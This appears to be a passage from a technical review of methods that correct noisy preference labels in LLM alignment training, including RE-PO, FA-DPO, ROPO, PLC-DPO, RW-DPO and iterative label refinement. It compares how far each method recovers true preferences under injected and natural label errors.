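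Errors in the test labels also hide some of the damage. If a quarter of them are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes, a perfect model scores 75%, and a one-point drop in measured accuracy corresponds to a two-point drop in real accuracy. The baseline of 63.3% in the length experiment would then mean the model ranks about 77% of pairs correctly.

Gao and colleagues avoided both problems by using a reward model to define the correct labels. But that model was trained on human labels, including any errors in them, and was also used to evaluate the results. The experiment also can't show whether training preserves an 80 to 20 split in people's preferences, because one response in each pair is defined as correct.

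Random flips also imitate human error poorly. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked human labels for a robot manipulation task against the task's reward. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another. The researchers treat these contradictions as noise and compare them with injected flips at rates approaching 50%. But careless mistakes alone would not push the rate above 50%, so the annotators were probably judging the robot by something the reward doesn't measure.

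## Controlled experiments: how much the corrections restore

Fixed-rate losses, such as robust and conservative DPO, apply one flip rate to every label. Since 2024 several groups have tried to estimate which individual labels are wrong, so that they can reverse, drop or downweight them. Researchers can check these estimates directly when they inject the flips themselves, because they know which labels they reversed. But most published results measure the trained model's performance, and a model can perform well without having learned the original preference.

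### What one label can reveal

These methods compare each label with the preference the model has learned from the rest of the data. Suppose the model gives the recorded winner a preference of p, and a label is correct with probability η = 1 − ε. The label is then either a correct record, with probability pη, or a flip, with probability (1 − p)(1 − η), and Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is correct:

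w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, build a training method on this formula, which they later renamed RE-PO.

Take the earlier pair with a true preference of 0.8 for y over y′ and a flip rate of 0.2, and suppose the model already has both numbers right. For a label in favour of y,

w = (0.8 × 0.8)/(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64/0.68 = 0.94.

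For a label in favour of y′,

w = (0.2 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

Of 100 labels, 32 favour y′, and half of those are flips. The formula gives the correct share but doesn't identify which 16 labels are flips, because all 32 look the same.

RE-PO counts each label as w of a vote for the recorded winner and 1 − w of a vote for the other response. The 68 labels for y then give y 64 votes, and the 32 labels for y′ give y another 16, for a total of 80 out of 100, so the model stays at 0.8. A method that reverses every doubtful label would turn all 32 into votes for y and learn a preference of 1. With a fixed flip rate, RE-PO leads to the same solution as forward correction.

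Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on any such method when each pair has only one label. Even if the true preference is known and each label has a 50% chance of having been flipped, the best guess about whether a label was flipped is wrong as often as people choose the less popular response, which is 20% of the time for P = 0.8. Finding every flip among n pairs requires reward differences of about log n or more. For the 19,852 pairs in their language-model experiment, that means a difference of 9.9, or a preference above 0.9999, on every pair, and few questions put to annotators are that one-sided.

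### Estimating the flip rate during training

RE-PO estimates η during training using expectation–maximization, a standard method for fitting models with unobserved quantities. It computes w for every label, trains the language model on the weighted votes, sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels, and repeats. This resembles the Dawid–Skene procedure, except that it uses the language model's predictions instead of other annotators' answers.

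Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones from any starting value, provided the model's preferences are already correct. But training is supposed to find those preferences, and when both are unknown, the starting value matters. For the single pair above, if the model starts with a preference of 0.5 for each response and the reliability starts at 0.9, the paper's default, the two steps converge to a preference of about 0.72 and a flip rate of about 0.09. These fit the 68 to 32 split exactly, but the true values are 0.8 and 0.2. Using many pairs can narrow the range of values that fit, under the conditions discussed earlier. In the paper's own ablation on unmodified data, a starting reliability of 0.9 gave a length-adjusted win rate of 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2, while 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 all gave about 31%.

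Cao and colleagues also tested the flip-rate estimate directly. They made copies of UltraFeedback with increasing numbers of flipped labels and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on each copy. They treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth, and the estimated reliability closely tracked the real one. It also did so with two simulated annotators, only one of whom became less reliable. This is good evidence that the estimate works when each pair has one right answer. GPT-4o gave only one verdict per pair, so P was always 0 or 1 and there were no genuine minority preferences to mistake for flips.

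FA-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, learns a flip rate for each pair and reverses the label when the estimated rate is above one half. During a warm-up, the flip function learns from the language model's early predictions, before the model has memorised individual wrong labels. The flip function and the language model then train alternately, for 20 to 50 batches each. On one dataset with 20% of labels flipped, the warm-up raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%. Like RE-PO, the method needs to start from roughly the right preferences.

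### Reversing, dropping and discounting labels

PerpCorrect repairs the dataset before the main training run. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, base it on perplexity, which is low for text to which a model assigns high probability. For each pair they compute

log perplexity of the recorded winner − log perplexity of the recorded loser.

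In a model without preference training, this difference is centred on zero for both correct and flipped labels. Kong and colleagues train a surrogate model on about 50 pairs with trusted labels. The differences then form two overlapping bell curves that mirror each other, since flipping a label changes the sign of the difference. They fit both curves and pick out the most extreme pairs, which are the safest to classify. They reverse the labels of those at the high end, add the extreme pairs to the trusted ones and train the surrogate again. Each round moves the curves further apart. At the end they reverse every label above the point where the curves cross. (Some passages of the paper state this rule the wrong way round, but a high difference indicates a flipped label.) The remaining overlap gives an estimate of the share of wrong labels left in the repaired data, which a developer can use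 as ε in robust DPO.

Honest minority votes also fall under the curve for flipped labels, so PerpCorrect would reverse them along with the errors, as in the calculation that ended at a preference of 1.

ROPO keeps labels as recorded but limits the weight that DPO gives to labels that contradict the model's predictions. Liang and colleagues add α times the symmetric sigmoid loss to the DPO loss and rescale the sum so that the largest weight is 1. At α = 9, for example, the weight peaks when the model gives the recorded winner a 0.44 probability of being preferred, and falls to 0.36 as that probability approaches 0. Partway through training, ROPO drops a set share of the pairs, choosing those with the highest losses, and trains on the rest. It also samples new responses to the dropped prompts so that the prompts aren't lost.

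The change in the loss also matters for the filtering. Liang and colleagues compare a correct label and a flipped one on two pairs that both have P = 0.6, at a flip rate of 0.3. The DPO loss is certain to be higher for the flipped label only if the model is within 4 percentage points of its final preferences, which is hard to achieve halfway through training. At P = 0.8 and a flip rate of 0.2, the model only has to be within 18 points.

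*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) allows a label to be clean, flipped or a tie. It takes the model's DPO margin in favour of the recorded winner, subtracts a running average, divides by a running standard deviation, and converts the result into three weights with a fixed formula. The loss uses these weights to combine the ordinary DPO loss, the reversed one and a third that pulls the margin towards zero. The method does not estimate the flip rate. Because it subtracts the average margin, it treats a label with a below-average margin as suspicious even when that margin is positive, so some clean labels will always look like flips.

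Luo and colleagues designed their method, RW-DPO, to change fewer labels. Each pair has its own reliability weight, and the loss is forward correction with a flip rate of one minus that weight. About 20,000 free weights could fit any set of labels, so the method adds a penalty that keeps a weight at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label by more than a chosen number of standard deviations, 0.85 in the main language-model runs. The settings in those runs also kept every weight at about 0.54 or above. A label has no influence at a weight of 0.5, so RW-DPO could remove most of a label's influence in those runs but never reverse the label.

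### Results under injected flips

The table gives results from three studies as percentages. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the studies differ in how they flipped labels and in what they compared the trained model against. "By rule" means the researchers flipped the label of every pair whose features put it above a threshold.

| Study | Model, data and flips | Measure | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Corrections for individual pairs |
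|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback, 10% at random | Win rate against clean-label DPO | 45.9 | 43.9 | 49.4 | PLC-DPO 53.7, RW-DPO 53.4 |
| Luo and colleagues | The same, 20% at random | Win rate against clean-label DPO | 41.7 | 36.6 | 46.6 | PLC-DPO 54.2, RW-DPO 53.7 |
| Luo and colleagues | The same, 30% at random | Win rate against clean-label DPO | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 | PLC-DPO 54.0, RW-DPO 55.1 |
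| Luo and colleagues | The same, 30% at random | Accuracy on clean labels | 65.3 | 66.9 | 64.3 | PLC-DPO 61.0, RW-DPO 61.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback, 40% by rule | Accuracy on clean labels | 51.9 | 53.9 | 47.7 | ROPO 54.1, FA-DPO 70.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | The same, 40% by rule | Win rate against the starting model | 64.4 | 67.1 | 57.8 | ROPO 67.3, FA-DPO 69.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback, 40% by rule | Accuracy on clean labels | 65.0 | 65.7 | 64.0 | ROPO 66.6, FA-DPO 78.9 |
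| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B, HH-Golden, 40% by rule | Accuracy on clean labels | 58.6 | 60.9 | 56.8 | ROPO 62.0, FA-DPO 98.8 |
| Cho and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback, 30% at random | Win rate against clean-label DPO on 80 prompts | – | – | – | RE-PO 38.8, ROPO 56.9, PLC-DPO 61.9 |

FA-DPO's accuracy hardly depended on the number of flips. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was 78.8% at 20% flips and 78.9% at 40%. This could not happen with random flips, because a 40% rate multiplies the number of labels needed by 25. The flips here followed a rule, so a method that finds the rule can undo all of them with almost no loss. Robust DPO can't do this because it applies an average flip rate to pairs whose real rate is either 0 or 1.

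The test also suits FA-DPO because the injected flips came from the same kind of logistic function that the method fits, but Xu and colleagues made the task harder by limiting the method to the length features. Before flipping labels, they removed pairs with small score gaps from the UltraFeedback data, which left few close comparisons.

HH-Golden is an even easier dataset. It takes prompts from Anthropic's HH data and replaces the preferred responses with better ones from another source. Plain DPO reaches 98.9% accuracy on it with clean labels, so a model can nearly always tell the two kinds of response apart, and flipped labels are easy to spot. PerpCorrect's results come partly from this dataset. With Llama-2-7B and 10 to 40% of labels flipped at random, it ranked pairs more accurately than plain, conservative and robust DPO at every flip rate. These results show that PerpCorrect can find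 flipped labels in data with hardly any honest disagreement.

Liang and colleagues tested ROPO with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets, and its win rate fell by at most 4% when they flipped 40% of the labels. Xu and colleagues found it just as stable on UltraFeedback with Pythia-1B, where its win rate was 66.8% with no added flips and 67.3% with 40%. But its accuracy on clean labels fell from 70.8% to 54.1% over the same range, so the model lost most of what it had learned about the labels even though its win rate held steady.

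Filtering can also hurt performance when few labels are wrong. On Nectar, a preference dataset with comparatively clean labels, Cho and colleagues report that ROPO had a win rate of 25.9% against DPO trained on the same data. With 30% of labels flipped, ROPO's win rate was 69.3%. DPO was also trained on the flipped labels, so part of the rise comes from DPO getting worse.

PLC-DPO had the highest win rate at every flip rate on the 80-prompt test in the last row. But with so few prompts, each win rate has a standard error of five or six points, and the method did better with 20% of labels flipped (71.3) than with 5% (66.9). The table omits this test's results for a method called "rDPO". The paper's list of baselines cites a study on controlling answer length under that name, so those results may not be for robust DPO.

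### Why the true flip rate restores only part of the loss

Luo and colleagues gave robust DPO the exact rate at which they had flipped labels. With 10, 20 and 30% of labels flipped, plain DPO scored 4.1, 8.3 and 15.5 points lower than DPO trained on clean labels. Robust DPO recovered 3.5, 4.9 and 5.5 of those points, which is most of the loss at 10% but only about a third at 30%. Averaged over the three rates, robust DPO scored 45.3 and plain DPO 40.7.

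Much of the shortfall probably comes from information lost to the noise. As noted earlier, noise multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)², so the 19,852 noisy labels carry about as much information as 12,700 clean ones at a flip rate of 10%, 7,100 at 20% and 3,200 at 30%. Training plain DPO on a random 3,200 clean pairs would show how much of the loss at 30% this explains, but the study did not include that run.

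A simulation in the same paper shows this more clearly. Its true preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with known parameters, so the researchers could measure the relative error in the parameters. This error reflects the strength of each preference as well as its direction. The researchers tuned every method on clean validation data.

| Method | Relative error, no flips | 20% random flips | 30% random flips |
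|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (ordinary logistic regression) | 0.162 | 0.563 | 0.728 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.239 | 0.612 | 0.756 |
| Robust DPO | 0.445 | 0.303 | 0.436 |
| Forward correction | 0.311 | 0.289 | 0.404 |
| RW-DPO | 0.178 | 0.285 | 0.398 |

When 20% of the labels are flipped, correction with a single flip rate removes most of the added error, but no method brings the error back to 0.162. Conservative DPO does worse than no correction, as the theory predicts. RW-DPO does only slightly better than forward correction, so trying to identify the wrong labels adds little when the flips are random. Its advantage is clearer when no labels are flipped, because the two losses with a fixed flip rate do worse by assuming that some are.

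In the language-model runs, training itself also limits what robust DPO can do. At the start, the model's margins are all close to zero, and each loss gives every label the same weight. At a flip rate of 30%, that weight is 0.5 in plain DPO, 0.2 in conservative DPO and 1.25 in robust DPO. AdamW, the optimizer used in these runs, largely cancels such constant factors, so the three methods should behave alike until the margins have grown. The results fit this. After one pass over the data, their win rates at each flip rate were within 1.5 points of one another. Robust DPO pulled ahead only in the second pass. That pass reused the same single label for each pair, including the flipped ones, which robust DPO weights more heavily than plain DPO does.

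Errors already in UltraFeedback can't explain the shortfall, because the clean-label model was trained on them too. Undoing only the injected flips should therefore be enough to match that model's performance.

### Winning without recovering the preference

A method that undid every injected flip and changed nothing else would tie with clean-label DPO, for a win rate of 50%. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO exceeded 50% at every flip rate, and also with no injected flips, where their win rates were 53.8% and 52.8%. Something other than removing the injected flips must therefore be improving the win rate.

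Accuracy on held-out clean labels moved the other way. As the flip rate rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 65.1 to 61.2% for RW-DPO and from 64.0 to 61.0% for PLC-DPO, but only from 66.7 to 65.3% for plain DPO. The flips therefore reduced agreement with the original labels more for the two methods with the best win rates than for the method with no correction. At 30% flips, conservative DPO had the lowest win rate and the highest accuracy.

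RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11 to 13% of the clean ones. About 70% of the flipped labels therefore kept their full weight, and at least half of the flagged labels were correct. PLC-DPO corrected flipped and clean pairs at the same rate, as random selection would, yet its win rate was just as high. These results also make it hard to attribute the win rates to finding the flips. However, Luo and colleagues had to reconstruct PLC-DPO's corrections from the final model, which may have memorised many flipped labels by then, so the method may have found more of them earlier.

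A more likely explanation is that both methods move the model further from its starting point. Giving less weight to labels that the model contradicts lets its margins grow faster, an effect Luo and colleagues note and try to control. With no injected flips, one pass of RW-DPO nearly matched two passes of DPO, winning 48.8% of comparisons against the two-pass model, while one pass of DPO won only 37.8%. RW-DPO was also not robust to flips after one pass, since its win rate fell from 46.2% at 10% flips to 31.6% at 30%. Luo and colleagues attribute the improvement in the second pass to sharper margins, which make the flags more accurate. The flags' precision did rise, but only from 17–42% to 24–50%.

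Removing hard pairs could have a similar effect. A label that the model contradicts may be wrong, or it may be a correct label on a difficult question. Cao and colleagues note that Selective DPO filters out examples too difficult for the model, and that difficulty is unrelated to whether a label is correct. In an ablation of PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback with no injected flips, just giving uncertain labels less weight produced an average win rate of 53.4% against DPO. The full method reached 59.0%, which fell to 51.6% without the option to reverse labels. Reversal therefore contributes most of the gain.

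It is unclear whether those reversals repair real errors in UltraFeedback. Cho and colleagues found that a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the dataset's labels, and that PLC-DPO's flip weights predicted fairly well which ones. But the same reward model judged the win rates, in their study and in Luo's. The result shows that PLC-DPO moves the model from the dataset's labels towards the reward model's judgements, but not which of the two is closer to what people prefer. On the 80 Vicuna prompts, the 7-billion-parameter version's win rate against DPO was 61.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, compared with 76.9% under the reward model.

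Win rates against the starting model are an even weaker measure of recovery. In the rule-based test with Pythia-1B, plain DPO trained with 40% of the labels flipped ranked 51.9% of clean pairs correctly, which is close to chance. It still beat the starting model in 64.4% of comparisons, compared with 67.0% when trained on clean labels.

### Direct measures of recovery

Some of these studies measure recovery itself. Xu and colleagues measure FA-DPO's accuracy on clean labels and show that its predicted flip probabilities clearly separate flipped from unflipped pairs. RE-PO's test compares estimated flip rates with real ones. Liang and colleagues report how many of the pairs ROPO dropped were really flipped. Luo and colleagues measure accuracy, detection and, in simulation, the error in the preferences themselves.

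Flipped labels are easiest to detect when the flips are obvious. In one simulation, Luo and colleagues flipped labels only on pairs where at least 97% of people would agree. RW-DPO found 95% of the flips, and 91% of its flags were correct. PLC-DPO found 99%, but only 35% of its flags were correct. In an experiment with a language model and flips spread over all kinds of pairs, no more than half of RW-DPO's flags were correct.

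Cho and colleagues measure detection by the probability that a flipped pair gets a higher flip weight than an unflipped one, where 0.5 is guessing. With 20% of labels flipped at random, PLC-DPO scored 0.73. When they flipped hard pairs instead, it scored 0.59 at a flip rate of 30% and only 0.29 at 5%, which means the real flips usually got lower flip weights than the other pairs. At the 5% rate, "flipped" was the most likely state for 26% of all pairs. Perhaps the model already tended to favor the originally rejected response on many of these hard pairs, so flipping the labels made them agree with the model. The average flip weight does rise with the flip rate, which Cho and colleagues present as a sign that the weights respond to noise, but at low rates the weight mostly goes to the wrong pairs.

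None of the language-model tests measures whether a correction preserves the strength of a preference. Their clean data has only one label per pair, so accuracy can show that a model favours the right response but not whether the correction preserved an 80 to 20 split. Only the simulation tests this, because its true probabilities are known. Researchers could run a similar test with language models by drawing labels from a reward model's Bradley–Terry probabilities, as Aouad and colleagues did in their scaling study, then flipping some labels and comparing the recovered preferences with the original probabilities.

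None of these methods corrects errors that many labels share, because the model learns the error and then rates the correct labels as likely to be wrong. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this for RW-DPO. If the flips consistently follow some other feature of the responses, DPO learns that feature, and a correction that starts from DPO stays close to what DPO learned. In their simulation with 40% of labels flipped in this way, no method recovered the direction of the preferences. Correction can even make the result worse, as in the earlier example where a plain answer A has P = 0.6 but gets only 42% of the labels against a polished one. Since 18% of those labels are wrong, a developer might reasonably assume a flip rate of 0.2. The posterior calculation then rates the labels favoring A as less reliable, and training settles at a preference of 0.37 for A, further from the true 0.6 than the uncorrected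 0.42.

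## Trials on data whose errors were not injected

Nobody knows which labels are wrong in an ordinary preference dataset. Researchers who try a correction on such data usually train one model with the correction and one without, then use an AI judge to decide which model answers better. A better result with the correction is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that the correction found the wrong labels.

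### Gains on ordinary datasets

In *RE-PO*, the newest version of their paper, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) added RE-PO's label weights to four training losses: DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO (a variant that also directly raises the probability of the preferred response). They trained on two sets of model-written answers to UltraFeedback prompts and flipped no labels. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

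| Loss | Mistral-7B: standard | With label smoothing | With RE-PO | Llama-3-8B: standard | With label smoothing | With RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO improved on the standard loss in all eight cases, by 1.3 to 7.0 points, and beat label smoothing in six. Robust DPO scored 28.1 with Mistral and 37.3 with Llama, both slightly worse than plain DPO.

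The 7-point gain depends on the settings. Cao and colleagues tried seven other choices of starting reliability or update speed with Mistral, and these gained an average of only about 2.8 points over DPO. They compared settings on the same benchmark they used to report the main result, so the 7 points probably include some luck.

Another trial used MultiPref, a dataset labeled by 227 people that records who gave each label, so RE-PO could estimate each annotator's reliability. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the judge, the gains were 2.7 points for Mistral and 4.1 for Llama, so they don't depend on a single judge.

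The reliability estimates are harder to trust. Most annotators' estimates ended up close to 1, with a tail of much lower values. But when Cao and colleagues raised the starting value from 0.80 to 0.99, most estimates moved even closer to 1. Either training ended before the estimates settled, or more than one set of reliabilities fits the labels. An annotator with a low estimate may be careless, or may have tastes that the model has learned to count as errors.

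Some of the labels that RE-PO rates as unlikely to be correct look like errors. One UltraFeedback prompt asks for a single number that classifies a text about a film. The response labelled as preferred gives the right number and then rambles through unrequested problems, while the rejected response gives the number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a probability of 0.037 that this label is correct. Cao and colleagues chose such cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often the labels RE-PO rates as unlikely are actually wrong.

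FA-DPO, which learns a separate flip rate for each pair, also improved one measure on unmodified data. Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on the full UltraFeedback set, and accuracy on held-out labels rose from 68.2% with DPO to 73.1% with FA-DPO. They had removed pairs with small score gaps from the test set, so the gain was in predicting the dataset's clearer labels. FA-DPO's answers were no better than DPO's, with win rates against the starting model of 66.9% and 67.0% as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

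Correcting for label noise can make results worse when few labels are wrong. On HH-Golden, where the two responses are easy to tell apart, plain DPO won 87.0% of comparisons with the starting model. Robust DPO won 77.3% and ROPO 70.5%, while FA-DPO won 88.7%.

### Dropping suspect labels

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning a dataset before training. They applied each method to four unmodified datasets, trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data. They report how often the cleaned-data model won or tied. Because ties count as successes, two equally good models could both score above 50%.

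Yeh and Li tested five ways of flagging labels on four datasets, either dropping the flagged pairs or reversing their labels. Dropping did better in 14 of the 20 comparisons, reversing did better in five, and one was a tie. The most consistent method used a committee of six public reward models and dropped every pair on which more than half of them disagreed with the label. It scored between 65% and 77% on the four datasets. Reversing those labels instead gave 69.5% on Anthropic's HH data, but only 55% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 49.5% on HelpSteer2.

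This makes sense if many of the flagged labels are actually correct. Dropping a correct label loses some data, but reversing it creates a new error. If half of the flagged labels are correct, reversing every flagged label adds as many errors as it removes.

Two of the 13 methods don't use the labels. They keep 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or diversity, and discard the rest. Choosing by complexity gave the highest score of any method on the HH data (76%) and on PKU-SafeRLHF (78%). So a model can improve after cleaning even if the method can't detect wrong labels.

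### Repairing the demonstrations instead

One way to study realistic errors is to give tasks with known answers to supervisors who often get them wrong. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) did this in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, using small language models and people working under time limits as supervisors. The supervisors provided both preference labels and demonstrations, which are example answers for the model to imitate.

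In the simulations, they split each training set in half. A small model learned from the correct answers in one half and then wrote demonstrations, some containing mistakes, for the other half. Another copy of the small model learned to pick the better of two answers and provided the preference labels. A larger model then trained on the demonstrations and went through several rounds of DPO on the labels. The tasks were school mathematics problems (GSM8K), database queries (BIRD), and a mix of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests (SaferPaca). The small models had 2 or 7 billion parameters and the larger models 7 or 70 billion.

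After learning to imitate the flawed demonstrations, the larger model outperformed the small model that supervised it on every task, but fell far short of a model trained on correct answers. Further training with DPO helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the larger model worse. When Ye and colleagues replaced the small model's preference labels with correct ones on GSM8K, DPO improved the larger model, so label errors were a large part of the problem.

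The best strength for β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, depended on whether the labels were correct. With correct labels, a weak penalty worked best. With the small model's labels, a weak penalty let the model learn the labels' errors, and only a narrow range of strong penalties gave any improvement. But a strong penalty also preserves the mistakes that the starting model learned from the demonstrations.

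Iterative label refinement, or ILR, uses comparisons to repair the demonstrations. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it has not seen. A model that had trained on a prompt would tend to repeat the mistake in its demonstration.
4. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
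5. Replace the demonstrations that lost, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round in the simulations, starting with the comparisons in which the supervisor was most confident.

A new model then trains from scratch on the repaired data. It can therefore move far from the first model without inheriting its errors.

An unreliable supervisor can still help. Suppose 30 of 100 demonstrations are correct, 40 of the new answers are correct, and the two are independent. In 28 cases the new answer is right and the demonstration is wrong, and in 18 cases the reverse holds. A supervisor who picks the right answer 70% of the time replaces about 20 wrong demonstrations with correct answers and about 5 correct ones with wrong answers, so the number of correct demonstrations rises from 30 to about 44 if there is no limit on replacements. The supervisor's comparisons are necessary, because performance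 fell on every task when Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without them.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K when a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
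| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Neither noise-corrected loss prevented DPO from losing accuracy. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the small model's errors are systematic, while both losses assume random flips. Conservative DPO, which penalises large margins, lost less accuracy than robust DPO, which rewards them. This fits the finding that a stronger penalty is needed when labels are bad.

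In the human study, online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and 30 seconds to a minute to make each comparison. GPT-4o judged the answers of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on this data. ILR improved the model in both rounds. DPO with a weak penalty improved it quickly before levelling off, while DPO with a strong penalty improved it slowly. One demonstration described a "random forest" as a forest missing from maps, and another worker replaced it with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method.

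The human study provides less evidence about bad preference labels than the simulations do. Its results most resembled the simulation with bad demonstrations and correct comparisons, and Ye and colleagues conclude that comparing these answers stayed fairly easy even under time pressure. They tested only DPO, so a separate reward model might be less affected by bad labels.

ILR uses the supervisor's preference only to choose which of two texts makes the better example, so it does not require a measure of how strong the preference is. It also does not estimate the original preference. If the supervisor reliably favours polished wrong answers, ILR will put those answers into the demonstrations.

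### Correcting a reward that is sometimes wrong

When answers can be checked, developers can measure a reward signal's error rate directly. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, did this for reward models that grade single answers as right (1) or wrong (0). GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average.

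Two error rates describe the grader: ρ₊, the share of wrong answers that it rewards, and ρ₋, the share of right answers that it rejects. El Mansouri and colleagues sampled 20% of the dataset, where they had the correct answers, and corrupted half of these to get an equal number of wrong ones. They then ran the reward model on all of them and counted its mistakes. (The formula they print for the rates can't give a value above one half, yet they report a rate of 0.53, so the formula is probably a misprint.)

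The corrected reward is

(recorded reward − ρ₊)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

which equals the true reward on average. This is the inverse formula for flipped labels, with two rates instead of one. The table shows the estimated rates and the final accuracy on GSM8K and on APPS, a set of programming problems. These runs used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by its standard deviation.

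| Task and reward model | ρ₊ | ρ₋ | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected → corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 72.6% → 74.9% | 64.0% → 68.5% |
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 70.9% → 73.2% | 52.5% → 59.2% |
| APPS, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.231 | 9.0% → 10.5% | 8.6% → 8.7% |

The correction only rescales the signal. Subtracting the group's average cancels the −ρ₊, which is the same for every answer in the group, and leaves the uncorrected signal divided by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. For AceMath this multiplies the signal by 1.7, which has nearly the same effect as dividing the penalty β by 1.7. As with uniform flips in Nash learning, a developer might get the same gain by tuning β, without estimating any error rates.

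In standard GRPO even this effect disappears, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant factor. El Mansouri and colleagues point this out and add an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. In a test with injected errors, accuracy was 75.7% without the correction, 75.4% with the correction alone, and 77.9% with both the correction and the estimated standard deviation. Perfect rewards gave 78.4%.

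The error rates are also averages, which the researchers measured on correct answers they had altered. During training, the model writes its own wrong answers, and the ones that the grader rewards become more likely. The share of wrong answers that earn a reward could therefore rise above the original estimate, and a developer would notice only by measuring it again during training.

### Relabelling a trusted sample

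Preference data has no ground-truth labels, which *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes as a particular difficulty because annotators differ from one another. The closest substitute is a sample that careful people have relabelled.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, based a large relabelling effort on such a sample. Human annotators produced "gold" labels under a protocol that required them to check factual claims with a search engine and to check code by running it. A group of strong language models then labelled many more pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the gold ones, and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong. After eight rounds, which covered about a million pairs, they used the reward models to filter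 the rest automatically. They kept 26 million of 40 million pairs.

The 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on this data with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also found that variants of an earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model with modified losses had lower average scores than the original. They caution that this holds only for that family of models, but it suggests that better labels can help more than a more robust loss.

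The 14 million missing pairs are not an estimate of the flip rate, since a filter also removes pairs for other reasons. To estimate the flip rate, one would compare the original labels with trusted ones on a random sample, and allow for honest disagreement. Let d be the share of labels that the trusted labels contradict, and D the share they would contradict if no annotator had made an error. Then, for uniform noise,

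d = D + ε(1 − 2D), so ε = (d − D)/(1 − 2D).

When Yeh, Wang and colleagues relabelled 160 pairs of the HH data, they contradicted 25% of the labels. The flip rate is 25% if the relabellers and the original annotators never honestly differed in taste, but only about 8% if they differed on 20% of pairs. With 160 pairs, the 95% interval for the share of labels contradicted is roughly 18 to 32%, and narrowing it to 2 points either way would take about 1,800 pairs. To find how often tastes differed, the relabellers could talk to the original annotators, or ask them to judge the same pairs again with more time.

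A model trained on the noisy labels can't replace the trusted sample. In *RLTHF* (2025), the researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels, reversed every label it disagreed with (25% in HH and 20% in the TL;DR summaries), and treated the result as the ground truth. But if every pair had P = 0.75 and nobody made an error, a perfect reward model would also disagree with 25% of the labels. DPO achieved higher win rates with the modified labels than with the original ones, which the researchers take as a sign that they corrected more labels than they spoiled. This follows only if the judge is right about which answers are better.

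### When the judge shares the bias

If the judge has the same bias as the annotators, a method that keeps the bias can score higher than one that removes it. In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer a plain answer A, but annotators' errors favour a polished answer B. The model trained with the correct preference gives A 73% of the time, and the model trained on the noisy labels gives it 31% of the time. Suppose an AI judge has learned the annotators' bias and always picks B over A, with ties split evenly. The noisy model then wins 71% of comparisons against the corrected one, although careful people would prefer it in only 46%.

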